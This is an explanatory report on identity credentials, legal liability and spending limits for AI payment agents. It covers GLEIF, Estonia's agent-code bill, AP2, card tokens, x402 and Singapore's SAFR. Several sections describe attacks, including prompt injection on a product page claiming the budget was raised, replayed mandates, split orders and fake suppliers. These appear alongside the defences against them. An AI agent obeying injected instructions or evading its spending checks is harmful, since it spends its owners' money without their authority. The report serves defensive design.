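The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) could identify the company responsible for an agent. It is a 20-character code for companies and other organisations, which regulators around the world already use to identify the parties to financial transactions. Anyone can copy an LEI from a public database and paste it into an order, so the code alone doesn't prove who sent the order. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which runs the system, therefore also offers a verifiable LEI, a signed credential that a company can use to prove the code is its own.

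GLEIF proposes to extend the chain of signatures to agents. A company with a verifiable LEI gives its treasury officer a credential for her role, and she signs an "Agent Mandate Credential" for the payment agent. This credential serves as the agent's identity, and a second, linked credential contains its tasks and limits. A supplier in another country could follow the signatures from the agent to the officer to the company, even without having dealt with any of them before.

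In GLEIF's planned pilot, the agent receives an invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery confirmation, and prepares a payment. A separate program checks sanctions lists and spending totals before the payment is sent. Companies often require one employee to prepare a payment and another to approve it, so the credentials must support several signatures.

GLEIF, which proposed the scheme, would run part of it. It acknowledges that agents may work in groups and exist only briefly, so companies would have to issue and withdraw credentials constantly, and a system that needs an outside issuer at every step could struggle to keep up. The small firm would also have to obtain an LEI and renew it every year. That may be worthwhile for a company that pays suppliers on three continents, but a local stationer who already knows the firm has little use for the LEI.

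### Estonia's plan for AI ID codes

Estonia is the first country to attempt an official link between people and their agents. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal from Eesti.ai, an advisory board he had set up, to develop digital identities for AI agents, or "AI ID codes". The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes agents that act for people, companies or organisations within limits that others can verify and audit. Users could restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or staying within a set financial limit. At present they may have to give an AI assistant access to all their services and data. The announcement gave no start date or rules on liability.

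Michal called the idea "an AI personal identification code" in a post that ERR News reproduced in *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). Bloomberg's headline was "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers", and a former Estonian minister wrote of the first official non-human member of society.

Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, argues in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that nearly all of this coverage misunderstood the plan. Writing in a personal capacity, he says the plan extends a system of delegation that Estonians already use, without creating new rights or legal personhood for agents.

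Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code, which banks, pharmacies and state registers all use to identify them. The code is not secret and gives no access by itself, because logging in also takes an ID card or phone and a PIN. Other records establish who may act for whom. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, with rights that the company has given her, so the tax authority can tell that she is not the client, what she may do and when those rights end. If the client's software files the same return through the client's login, the tax authority sees only the client.

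Ilves describes a design in which a person would receive a second code for use by machines. It would have the same format as the personal code but visibly belong to another series, perhaps starting with 9, and a separate register would link it to the person. One code could serve dozens of agents, however often the person replaced them, so it would show that a machine is acting for a particular person but not identify the model, configured agent, instance or task, as a credential for an agent usually does. A service that needed to know which machine was acting would have to find out some other way.

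Later official statements support Ilves's reading over Bloomberg's. In ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, Anni Lehari, who leads the AI agent project Aruait at the state's Information System Authority (RIA), said that agents would not receive personal identification codes and that the announcement had been a communications tactic. If an agent obtains a building permit and something goes wrong, the person remains responsible. Peeter P. Mõtsküla, who wrote that agents "need collars, not passports", was one of several Estonian lawyers who had attacked the original idea.

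By October the plan had become a bill. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* explains that people could register an "agent code" in a central database, where others could check which agent acts for whom. The first version let companies register agents and let one person register several. The October version lets only private individuals register, with one agent each. This is narrower than the design Ilves described, and the small firm could not use it.

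According to Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026), the consultation lasted 12 days and no ministry approved the bill by the deadline. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, submitted 11 pages of objections and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Its main technical point was that a registered code achieves nothing unless the agent can also prove that it is entitled to use the code, as people do with their ID cards and PINs. If the agent's method is weaker and people give the agent all their powers, Cybernetica argued, the whole system becomes less secure. The national IT association supported the government's direction but wanted the bill to ensure that the person stays responsible.

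Liina Vahtras, the minister in charge, replied that registration would be voluntary and nobody would have to accept the codes. She wanted the law in place first so that the technology would not have to wait for it later. If giving agents their own means of logging in and signing proved too complicated or expensive, she said, nothing would happen. Her defence makes the bill look harmless, but she also concedes Cybernetica's point that the essential part does not exist yet. The cabinet approved the bill, an amendment to the Public Information Act, on 12 November (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*).

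The Aruait project is working on how a public service checks an agent's authority. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* separates access to information, actions such as submitting an application, and approval or signature by a person. Permission for one should not imply permission for another. The project has €1 million and runs until April 2028, so Estonia may have a law on agent codes well before its public services have a tested way to rely on them.

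### What a credential proves in law

A credential can help prove who acted and with whose permission. Several bodies of law determine who pays, and they do not all treat an agent's mistake the same way.

*Agency law* governs people who act for others. A principal has to honour what an agent does within the authority she gave it. She may also have to honour acts beyond that authority if her own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the agent was authorised. An AI agent is not a person, so courts may well treat it as the principal's tool instead, but the two approaches often lead to the same result. The toner supplier could not have known about the €500 limit, so the firm would probably owe the €1,900. If the agent had shown the supplier a mandate for €500, the supplier would have had a much weaker claim to the other €1,400.

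*Contract law* applies to the firm's contracts with both the supplier and the developer. The supplier contract can be valid even though no person reviewed the order. In the US, the federal E-Sign Act (2000) provides that a contract does not fail merely because an "electronic agent" helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. For the developer contract, GLEIF's review of the legal literature cites a warning by Mollod and other lawyers that courts will probably look first at the agent's terms of service, and that vendors will use those terms to shift as much responsibility as they can to their customers.

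*Product liability* offers the firm little. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss such as surplus toner. Most US states also allow claims for purely financial losses from a defective product only under a contract.

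Specialists disagree about how much new law agents require. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records that some participants at a meeting in June saw identity as a red herring, because the law has long dealt with automated trading and other software. Yet the same notes list among the main obstacles the lack of any legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. In one of their examples, a consumer sets a maximum of £200 and the agent finds the right product for £202. The participants thought that shops would have to decide whether to deal with agents that exceed their limits in this way. Nobody will sue over £2, but an overspend of €1,400 raises the same legal question.

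### Who bears an overspend under payment law

*Payment law* determines whether the bank must refund the money. Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit card transactions and other electronic transfers from accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It does not cover business accounts, so if the small firm were in the US, it would have to rely on its contract with the bank and the card network's rules.

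Suppose instead the owner lives in the US and lets the agent buy things for her home with her personal debit card. She tells it to spend at most $500 a week, and it spends $1,900. Regulation E limits her loss only if the transfer was "unauthorized", meaning that someone else initiated it without actual authority and she received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person she gave her card or access code to, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority she gave.

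The regulation was written with people in mind, and "person" means a human being or an organisation. Even so, she most likely bears the whole $1,900, because she initiated the payment herself if the agent counts as her tool, and she gave it her card if a court treats it like a person. Her best hope is to return the goods.

She is better off if a thief steals the card details from the agent and uses them. That transfer is unauthorised, and her loss is at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. It can reach $500 if she takes longer, and more if she doesn't report fraud shown on a statement within 60 days. A criminal could also hide instructions on a web page that lead her own agent to make a payment with the card she gave it. This attack falls between these cases, and Regulation E has no express rule for it. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer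 was authorised, so a record of what she permitted and what instructions the agent received could decide the case.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), which the EU has been preparing to replace, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. If she denies having consented, the bank must show that it authenticated the payment correctly, and its own record of the card's use is not necessarily enough. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if somebody used a lost or stolen card, and the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

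If the owner in the toner example paid as a consumer, she can argue that she consented to €500 and no more. The bank can answer that the agent used her card in the agreed way and that the bank never saw her instructions. The directive does not settle the point, but the bank's argument looks stronger. However, if she agreed the €500 limit with the bank itself, as the directive allows, and the bank let €1,900 through, she has a good case for a refund because the limit is part of the agreement under which she pays.

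The directive requires customers to take reasonable steps to protect their security credentials, and GLEIF notes that payment contracts set strict rules against sharing them. A bank might therefore call it gross negligence for a customer to give an agent her password. A separate credential for the agent would remove that argument.

The firm may have even less protection because it is a business. The directive lets banks and business customers agree to drop several of these rules, including the bank's burden of proof and the €50 cap, although a member state may choose to give very small businesses the same protection as consumers. The owner would do well to read the contract before she connects the agent to the firm's account.

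### When the name on record is worth little

All of this assumes that the credential can be traced to someone who exists and can pay, which a fraudster has good reason to prevent.

*A front company* can pass every check in the chain. It has an entry in the company register, a director with a valid passport and perhaps an LEI, but the director may be a stand-in who has never met the people giving the orders. A company identifier proves which company is acting, and GLEIF's records can include parent companies, but they do not necessarily reveal the people who ultimately control it. Banks normally have to look for those people, but they may have less to check against since March 2025, when the US exempted domestic companies from reporting their real owners to FinCEN. An issuer could give new companies low transaction limits and raise them after some months of normal trading. A fraudster could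 wait for the higher limits, but waiting would cost money and leave records.

If someone registers an agent with a stolen identity, the register of operators names the victim instead of the person responsible. The more suppliers and courts trust the register, the harder it becomes for the victim to show that the agent was never hers. The issuer should therefore require a fresh signature from the named person's own identity card or phone, and notify that person through a separate channel whenever somebody registers an agent in their name.

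An operator abroad may be real and solvent but still out of reach. According to the Clifford Chance notes, agents' payments cross borders, while every set of rules under discussion is national. A supplier in Lyon could win a judgment against an operator on another continent and spend more than €1,900 trying to collect it. An issuer could require foreign operators to name a local representative who accepts liability. This would move the risk to someone within reach, but add a cost that a small honest operator may be unable to afford.

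*An operator without assets* can't cover a supplier's loss, even if the operator is honest, local and correctly identified. Identification helps least here because the supplier already knows who is responsible. The remedy has to be money that somebody sets aside beforehand.

The operator can pay a deposit to the issuer or another neutral party, which uses it to compensate anyone the agent harms. The deposit has to match what the agent could spend before somebody notices a fault. If a fault costs €500 a week and goes unnoticed for six weeks, the deposit would need to be €3,000. A firm that can afford a €500 weekly limit may not want to lock up six times as much.

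Insurance could spread the cost of losses caused by agents. Participants at the roundtable suggested insurance and staking, a form of deposit, for high-value transactions, with lighter checks for small ones. An insurer would have its own reasons to ask who runs an agent and how tightly the operator limits it. However, ordinary policies tend to exclude deliberate fraud by the policyholder, which is the risk a supplier fears from a front company. Compulsory motor insurance often handles a similar problem by compensating the victim first and then recovering the money from the driver, and a scheme for agents could do the same. Honest operators, like honest drivers, would still object to paying for other people's fraud.

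Without any of these arrangements, the loss tends to fall on whoever regulators can reach. The roundtable notes warn that this will often be the banks, while the companies that build agents and payment protocols remain unregulated. The banks would probably pass the cost on through fees or refuse agents altogether. To price the risk instead, a bank or insurer has to know the most an agent can spend. A limit written in a mandate is reliable only if something blocks payments that exceed it.

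## Where are transaction limits recorded, and what enforces them?

The purchasing agent's €500 weekly limit could be a sentence in its instructions, a line in a signed mandate or a setting at the bank. Wherever it is recorded, the limit is enforced only if a program checks payments against it and can refuse them. That program also has to know what the agent has already spent that week, including at other shops.

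### Five places to keep a limit

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | If the agent tries to exceed it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The owner, or anyone whose text the agent obeys | The payment goes through | Nothing reliably |
| A signed credential or mandate | Whoever signed it, by signing a new one | A shop that checks the limit refuses the order | The order in front of that shop |
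| The agent's wallet | Whoever manages the wallet's settings | The wallet does not release the money | Payments from that wallet |
| The card issuer's account system | The card issuer, usually at the firm's request | The card issuer declines the payment | All payments with that card |
| The card network | The network, usually on the card issuer's instructions | The network declines the payment | Payments with that card on that network |

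The agent's instructions are the weakest place to record a limit because the agent has to enforce it on itself. It may add up the week's orders wrongly or obey instructions hidden on a web page, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a line on a product page could tell it that the owner has raised the budget to €5,000. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every AI model and agent as a potential attacker.

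The agent cannot alter a signed mandate without invalidating the signature, but it can take the mandate to a shop that never checks the limit. If the owner lowers the limit from €500 to €300, the old mandate stays valid until it expires or she revokes it.

A wallet is software or a service that holds a means of payment and releases money on request. It protects the firm only if it runs separately from the agent. An agent with the wallet's private key in its own files can sign payments without going through the wallet's checks.

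A limit enforced by the card issuer is harder to get around. In an example from the vendor Eco, a finance lead at a start-up wants an agent to renew three software subscriptions. The finance lead creates three single-use virtual cards (card numbers without a physical card), each with a spending cap and one permitted merchant. The agent cannot raise the caps, whatever it reads while renewing the subscriptions.

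A limit enforced by the card network is equally firm, but it applies only to that network's cards. If the owner has also given the agent her online banking password, the agent can make a bank transfer outside the card network. A company that wants to cap all of an agent's spending has to send every payment through one account or close the other routes.

### What a limit can count

A per-payment limit is the easiest to enforce because a shop can check it from the order alone. A cap of €200 per order would have stopped the €1,900 toner order, but not the same amount split into ten orders of €190.

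A limit *per period* needs a running total and a definition of the period. If the limit is €500 a week and the week starts at 00:00 on Monday, the agent can spend €500 on Sunday evening and another €500 a few hours later. A rolling limit of €500 in any seven days prevents this, but whoever enforces it must keep the date and amount of each payment instead of one total.

A limit *per payee* restricts which shops the agent may pay, or how much it may pay each one. It defends well against fake suppliers but helps less on an online marketplace, where thousands of sellers may appear to the bank as a single payee.

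Limits *per purpose* are the hardest to enforce. The card issuer normally receives a code for the shop's line of business, so it can restrict the agent to stationers but cannot tell whether a stationer sold the firm paper or a games console. The shop is therefore best placed to check what the agent buys, and the wallet or card issuer to check the total.

### Twenty shops and one €500 limit

When shops check a signed limit separately, it limits only what the agent can spend at each shop. Suppose the agent sends its signed €500 mandate to 20 shops on the same morning and orders €100 of goods from each. Every shop checks the signature, sees that €100 is less than €500, and correctly accepts the order, so the firm spends €2,000. In the worst case, every shop accepts an order for the full €500 and the firm spends €10,000.

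The shops could ask one shared service how much the agent has spent, then report each sale. This works when the orders arrive one at a time, but it can fail through what programmers call a race condition. If all 20 shops ask within the same second, they all learn that the agent has spent nothing, and they all accept.

To prevent it, the service has to check the remaining budget and set the money aside in one indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic reservation. It approves an order only if

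*amount ≤ limit − already spent − already reserved*.

The first €100 order reduces the remaining limit to €400, and the fifth reduces it to zero. The service refuses the other 15 orders, even though the firm has not yet paid for any of the first five.

| How the shops check | Orders accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, orders of €100 | 20 | €2,000 |
| Separately, orders of €500 | 20 | €10,000 |
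| Shared total that shops update after each sale, 20 orders of €100 at once | 20 | €2,000 |
| Shared counter that reserves first, 20 orders of €100 at once | 5 | €500 |

A card issuer already does something similar when it approves a payment and sets the money aside, but it usually checks the payment against the firm's balance or credit rather than an agent's weekly limit.

*APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay to use APIs, gives a formal guarantee that Σ*c* ≤ *B*, where *c* is the cost of each accepted request and *B* is the budget. The guarantee holds if the system checks its policy before it settles a payment and no cost is negative. When orders are simultaneous, the check must also count money that earlier orders have reserved, because 20 checks could finish before the first payment settles. Negative costs must be ruled out because a fake refund of €100 would let the agent overspend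 by €100. In tests, the system blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a spent payment token and all 20 attempts to use an invalid one. These tests were small, and their results don't show whether total spending stays within the budget.

The service counts reserved money as spent if the payment succeeds and releases it if the payment fails. If the shop's reply never arrives, the service cannot determine which happened. Releasing the money too early could allow an overspend, while holding it too long could block an order the firm needs. The final price can also differ from the reserved one, for example when the shop adds a delivery charge.

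An attacker could also start five €100 orders and abandon them to stop the agent from buying anything. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, lists blocking an authorised payment as one of six possible attacker goals. Reservations that expire after a few minutes make this attack less useful, but a slow shop may then lose a genuine order.

### Reservation in the Provable Authority protocol

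*Provable Authority*, whose protocol checks an agent's authority against its company's current records, builds a reservation into every payment. For an order from the purchasing agent, the sequence would be roughly as follows:

1. The agent proposes a payment. Its login credential lets it propose payments but not make them.
2. The system hashes the payer, payee, destination, amount, currency and other details into a fingerprint of that exact payment.
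3. A rules engine checks the agent's authority, the evidence about the parties and the limits, both per payment and in total. The company's own policy determines whether the result is to allow the payment, hold it, reject it or ask a person.
4. If the payment may go ahead, the system reserves the amount against the budget.
5. It issues a short-lived credential that works once, for that exact payment.
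6. The software that connects to the bank, card network or blockchain checks the credential and uses it up as it releases the payment.

A payment goes through only if ten conditions are all met at the last step. They include current authority, a valid reservation, any required approvals, a matching fingerprint and an unused credential.

The agent needs no human approval for payments within its limits. A new payee, a changed destination, a higher amount or an irreversible payment method requires approval from a person who has her own authority for that payment. She confirms the payment's exact digital fingerprint with a biometric check, such as a face or finger scan. Her approval covers only that payment and does not raise the agent's standing limit.

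Executives of ChainIT, the company that develops the protocol, wrote the paper, and they illustrate the protocol with a scenario instead of measuring a running system. Atomic reservation is a well-tested technique that booking systems use to avoid selling the same seat twice. It is less clear that many banks and payment networks would accept one company's credential as a condition of payment. The guarantee also covers only payments that pass through the final check, and an agent that still has the owner's password for a supplier's website can bypass that check.

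### Splitting the €500 among sub-agents

To keep its sub-agents from together spending more than €500, the agent has to give them shares of its budget that add up to no more than €500. It might give €200 to a sub-agent for paper, €150 to one for toner and €100 to one for packaging, and keep €50 for itself. If they all spend their full shares, including the agent, the total is €500.

The same rule applies when a sub-agent delegates part of its budget. If the paper sub-agent passes €80 of its €200 to another sub-agent, it has €120 left. Whoever approves the split must subtract each share from the parent's budget when the parent hands it out, without waiting for the sub-agent to spend it. Otherwise the parent could give away the same €200 twice.

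Fixed shares remove the need for one counter across all the sub-agents, but each share still needs its own counter. If 20 shops each check the paper sub-agent's €200 mandate separately, the sub-agent could spend €4,000. The firm could instead give each sub-agent a virtual card with its own cap and let the card issuer track the spending.

Shares can also tie up money that another sub-agent needs. If the firm runs out of paper in a week when it needs no toner, the paper sub-agent may be unable to place a €220 order while €150 sits unused in the toner sub-agent's share. The parent cannot safely reassign that €150 until the toner sub-agent's mandate has expired, or until the parent has revoked it and every relying party knows. A shared counter is more flexible because each sub-agent can have a cap of €300, and the counter checks every order against both that cap and the common €500 limit.

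The firm could divide the budget among shops in the same way. Twenty mandates of €25, each naming a different shop, would cap spending at €500 if every shop kept its own running total, but the agent could then not place a €100 order at any of them.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

AP2 separates what the agent may buy from how it may pay. A *checkout mandate* covers the goods and goes to the shop. A *payment mandate* covers the payment and goes to the shop's payment processor and to the credential provider, which is the wallet or other service that holds the firm's payment details. Each party therefore receives little beyond what it needs to check.

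Both mandates begin as "open" if the owner will not be present for the purchase. The owner reviews the conditions on a screen that no AI model controls, then signs. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief cannot use copies of them without the matching private key. When the agent has filled a basket, the shop signs the offer, and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase. The credential provider checks the payment mandates and releases a payment token. The shop checks the checkout mandates and charges the token through its payment processor, which checks that the token was meant for this purchase.

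The owner can cap each payment and total spending, and restrict the agent to listed shops, listed payment methods and a range of dates. She can also limit the purpose by listing acceptable products and quantities. This works well for a particular pair of shoes, but a firm that wants to permit "office supplies" would have to list every product it might need.

Version 0.2 of the protocol has no simple way to express a limit of €500 a week. A "weekly" condition sets the time between payments, so the agent can pay only once a week, and a budget covers the mandate's whole life and does not reset each week. The owner could sign a new €500 payment mandate every week and let the agent use it on demand. Developers may also define new types of condition, but a shop or wallet that does not recognise a condition has to treat it as failed.

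The documentation is also unclear about units. It defines the maximum for a payment in cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and it does not state the unit for a budget. A program that read 50,000 cents as €50,000 would raise the firm's limit a hundredfold.

The credential provider enforces the aggregate limit, along with the card network if it takes part. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, both must check the payment mandate against all its conditions, which for a budget means adding up earlier payments. The protocol has no rule for sharing the total between two credential providers, so the owner would be wise to permit only one payment method. It also defers the transfer of mandates between agents, so it does not yet cover budgets for sub-agents.

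The shopping agent is mainly responsible for preventing double spending. It may not present another open mandate until it has a signed receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Read literally, this rule would forbid a second purchase after a successful first one, even though the reason to have a budget is to allow more than one purchase. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the protocol does not require them to.

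This duty falls to an agent that the protocol treats as a potential attacker, so the designers divide the agent's software. The AI model chooses the goods, while conventional code keeps the receipts out of the model's reach and refuses to sign overlapping mandates. The protection depends on how well the two are separated. In a small firm, both may run on the same office computer, and an agent with broad access to that computer might be able to reach the key.

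### When one mandate pays twice

An agent can also overspend by reusing a valid authorisation, which is called a replay. This can happen by accident. If a shop replies slowly, the agent's software may treat the order as failed and send it again, so the firm pays twice for the same toner.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), working at eBay, argued in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* that AP2 protected a mandate's contents and expiry date but did not require anyone to prevent its reuse. They also argued that AP2 did not firmly tie a mandate to the intended shop when several shops used the same payment processor. Someone with access to a company's debugging logs could copy a valid mandate and use it before it expired.

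One system places a verifier between agents and shops. The verifier checks the mandate's signature and age, then hashes the task, agent, shop and permitted action and compares the result with a hash inside the mandate. A mandate for a paper supplier therefore fails at a toner supplier. The verifier then checks the mandate's one-time number, refusing the request if the number is already on record and recording it if not. Checking and recording happen in one step, so two copies of a mandate that arrive together cannot both pass.

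The researchers tested the verifier with simulated agents and a mock shop, and compared it with a basic verifier they wrote that checked only signatures and expiry dates. The new verifier stopped all of the replayed or redirected mandates, while the basic one stopped none. In one test of 5,000 requests, the new verifier also rejected no valid requests. At 10,000 transactions a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average.

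These results show that the checks are fast enough to be practical. The contrast between 0% and 100% is less informative, because the basic verifier had no means of detecting the attacks. It also doesn't show that real payment companies would miss them, since many already filter out duplicate payments. The February study appears to predate version 0.2, which ties each closed mandate to one purchase and one payee. Version 0.2 still doesn't require payment companies to reject overlapping mandates, though they may.

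Making each closed mandate single-use would not have helped with the 20 shops, because the agent signed a different one for each shop and used each one once. The firm needs both single-use closed mandates and a running total for the open mandate behind them.

### Mastercard's agentic tokens

Mastercard announced agentic tokens in April 2025 as part of its Agent Pay programme. The tokens extend a method phones already use for contactless payments. A token is a substitute card number that the network translates into the real one before the card issuer decides whether to approve the payment. If a purchasing agent has its own token, the issuer can recognise the agent's payments and cancel the token without cancelling the owner's card.

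The network or the card issuer is the natural place for an aggregate limit on a card token, because every payment with the token passes through both. If the limit is €500 and 20 shops each request €100, the card issuer can approve five requests and decline the rest, and no shop has to know about the others. Mastercard already lets card issuers cap spending on virtual cards and restrict the types of shop where they can be used.

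Somebody has to set any weekly limit separately from the token and decide whether it applies to the token, the card or the whole account. If it applies to each token, an agent with tokens for two cards has two limits.

Under AP2, a credential provider may pass the payment mandate to the network and receive a token limited to that purchase. The mandate is then evidence of what the owner allowed, and the card system blocks payments outside the token's limits.

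### x402 and stablecoins

x402 is a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025. It lets a program pay for a web request in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. When the agent requests a paid service, the server replies with the web's "payment required" code, 402, and a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount and sends the request again. The server, or a service working for it, checks the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain.

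In the protocol's basic scheme for dollar stablecoins, the signed message contains the payer, the payee, the exact amount, a time window and a one-time number. The program that manages the stablecoin rejects any number already used, so resending the message cannot move the money again. But nothing in the exchange links the payment to a weekly budget.

The aggregate limit therefore has to be in the wallet. The owner can use a wallet service that applies spending rules, or a smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain that can hold the money and track the total spent. More simply, she can top up a separate wallet to €500 in stablecoins every Monday. The agent cannot spend more than the wallet holds. The blockchain processes transfers in order, so if the agent sends 20 payments of €100 at once, only five can succeed.

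A seller that delivers after checking the signature, without waiting for the transfer, may be one of the 15 that do not get paid. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the firm that owns it depends on the seller for a refund, because no card issuer backs the payment.

### Checks before execution in Singapore

A bank that lets agents act on its own systems can check more than the amount of a transaction. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with a group of financial and technology companies. The white paper proposes a checkpoint between an agent's decision to act and the execution of that action.

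Before acting, the agent or the software around it produces a record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The first check is whether the agent matches its entry in a registry. The next step compares the action with the institution's rulebook, which can include laws, company policies, product rules and a customer's mandate. A "disposition engine" then chooses one of four outcomes, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* explains. For the purchasing agent, a bank might apply them as follows:

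- **Auto-execute:** €84 of paper from the usual supplier goes through.
- **Observe:** €190 of paper from the same supplier goes through, but the bank flags it for monitoring because the amount is unusual.
- **Escalate:** €450 to a supplier the firm has never used waits for a person.
- **Deny:** €1,900 of toner fails because it exceeds the limit.

A tamper-evident log records each decision and the rules behind it. Some rules, such as a limit on total exposure, give a definite answer. Treblle, which sells API management software, notes that others often involve probabilities, such as whether the agent has good evidence for an action. A bank can allow some uncertainty in judging whether an order looks strange, but checking whether a €520 order exceeds a €500 budget should give a definite answer.

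Fintech News Singapore reports that an institution can build the checkpoint into its agents or install a gateway that intercepts their outgoing requests. A gateway suits agents that already exist, but it misses any request that takes another route. The white paper's examples, from companies such as Mastercard, Visa and the Singaporean bank OCBC, show that large companies can fit the framework to their work, but they are not independent tests of how many bad payments it stops.

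SAFR is voluntary. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), it is not regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect, and it does not indicate what future guidance will contain. The small firm could look for a bank that offers such a check, but could not demand one from its own bank.

### Harmful purchases below the limit

No limit stops the agent from ordering €499 of toner that the firm doesn't need. If it does so every week for a year, the firm loses €25,948, far more than it lost on the €1,900 order that somebody noticed at once. A weekly limit restricts how fast the agent can spend money, but the total loss also depends on how soon someone checks the invoices.

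A hidden instruction on a web page could lead the agent to pay €120 for paper that costs €84 elsewhere. The shop and product would be permitted, and the price would be within budget. AP2's designers accept that an agent may choose badly in this way and rely on the mandate's conditions to limit the damage. Those conditions protect the firm's money reasonably well, but the price of a purchase can be a poor measure of the harm it does. A €12 browser extension could copy the firm's customer records, and a €30 list of stolen passwords could help an attacker break into another company.

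Limits on shops and products catch some of these purchases, if whoever wrote the lists anticipated them. Approval thresholds catch others, but an agent can stay under a €200 threshold by splitting a €480 order into three orders of €160. A bank could look for related orders, but separate purchases of paper, toner and boxes on the same morning would look much the same.

The hardest case is fraud spread across many agents. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same purchasing agent, and a fake supplier tricks each copy into spending €400. The supplier collects €400,000, while every firm stays within its limit. No firm could see the pattern from its own records. The supplier's bank or the card network could, because the payments all go to the same place, but many of them may have gone through by then.

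## What makes a credential hard to forge, steal or alter?

A shop that checks a €500 mandate assumes that nobody has changed the amount and that the firm gave the mandate to the agent presenting it. Vendors often promise this by calling a credential "tamper-resistant", but that term covers four different properties.

| Property | Main mechanism | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
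| Nobody can change the contents unnoticed | The issuer's digital signature | Someone raises €500 to €5,000 | A thief uses the unaltered credential |
| Nobody can copy the private key | Secure hardware | A thief signs orders from another computer | An intruder on the agent's computer has the hardware sign |
| The credential works only with approved software | Attestation, or a proof of which program ran | A modified agent uses the credential | The approved agent obeys a hidden instruction |
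| Nobody can rewrite the registry's history | An append-only log | The registry deletes or backdates an entry | An entry is false from the start |

### Signed contents

The issuer's signature reveals any change to the credential, but only if the shop checks it properly. Anyone can sign a credential with their own key, so the shop has to decide in advance which issuers it trusts.

A program that checks credentials also has to refuse any that have no signature. A common format for signed tokens lets the sender set the signature method to "none", and a badly written program might then accept whatever the token contains. The IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) prohibits that option for the signed messages it defines.

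A thief who obtains the issuer's private key can sign anything. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, produced hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. The signatures were genuine, so browsers accepted them until browser makers removed DigiNotar from the list of trusted issuers. An issuer that serves thousands of purchasing agents would be a similar target.

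### Tokens that need a key

A signature does not stop someone from stealing the whole credential, as attackers did with the Drift tokens. The standard by Fett and colleagues ties an OAuth token to a key pair, so a copy of the token is useless without the private key.

Suppose the owner of the small firm has clicked "allow" on a supplier's website, and her purchasing agent has generated a key pair. An order then takes four messages:

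1. **The agent requests a token.** It sends the supplier's login server the code that the owner's click produced, along with a signed proof. The proof contains the agent's public key, the address and type of the request, the time and a unique identifier.
2. **The login server returns a token.** It checks the proof and ties the token to the agent's key, usually by including a hash of the public key in the token.
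3. **The agent places the order.** It sends the token to the supplier's ordering service with a new proof. This proof describes the new request and also contains a hash of the token.
4. **The ordering service replies.** It checks that the proof is recent, that the signature is valid, and that the address, type of request and token all match. It also checks that the key in the proof is the one to which the login server tied the token. If any check fails, it refuses the order.

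A thief who has only the token cannot produce the proof in the third message. If the thief also copies the proof, they can repeat the request at the same address, but only for the seconds or minutes that the service accepts the proof. The service can prevent these repeats by remembering each proof's identifier and refusing any it has already seen. Fett and colleagues accept that this may be impractical when several servers handle the same address without sharing their records.

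Someone who controls the agent's computer can also prepare proofs in advance. The standard gives the example of a bank employee who signs proofs with future dates on a bank computer, then uses them on another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. To prevent proofs from being prepared early, the service can send the agent an unpredictable value that the next proof must include, because a proof without it shows only that somebody once had access to the key.

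Two weaknesses remain. The proof covers the address and type of the request but not its contents, so it would still be valid if somebody changed an order from 4 boxes to 40. The encrypted connection between the agent and the supplier normally prevents such a change, but a program that handles the order after decryption could still make it. The other weakness is that an older service built for bearer tokens will probably ignore the hash of the key and accept a stolen token from anyone. If one token opens several of the supplier's services, a thief needs to find only one that has not been updated.

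### Signed web requests

Key-bound tokens require the owner to have an account with the shop, so they do not help when an agent visits for the first time. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for identifying automated visitors to websites, needs no account. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that the company providing an agent publish its public keys at a fixed web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address in it. The shop then fetches the keys and checks the signature. The address stays the same when the provider changes its keys, so the shop can still recognise the agent on later visits.

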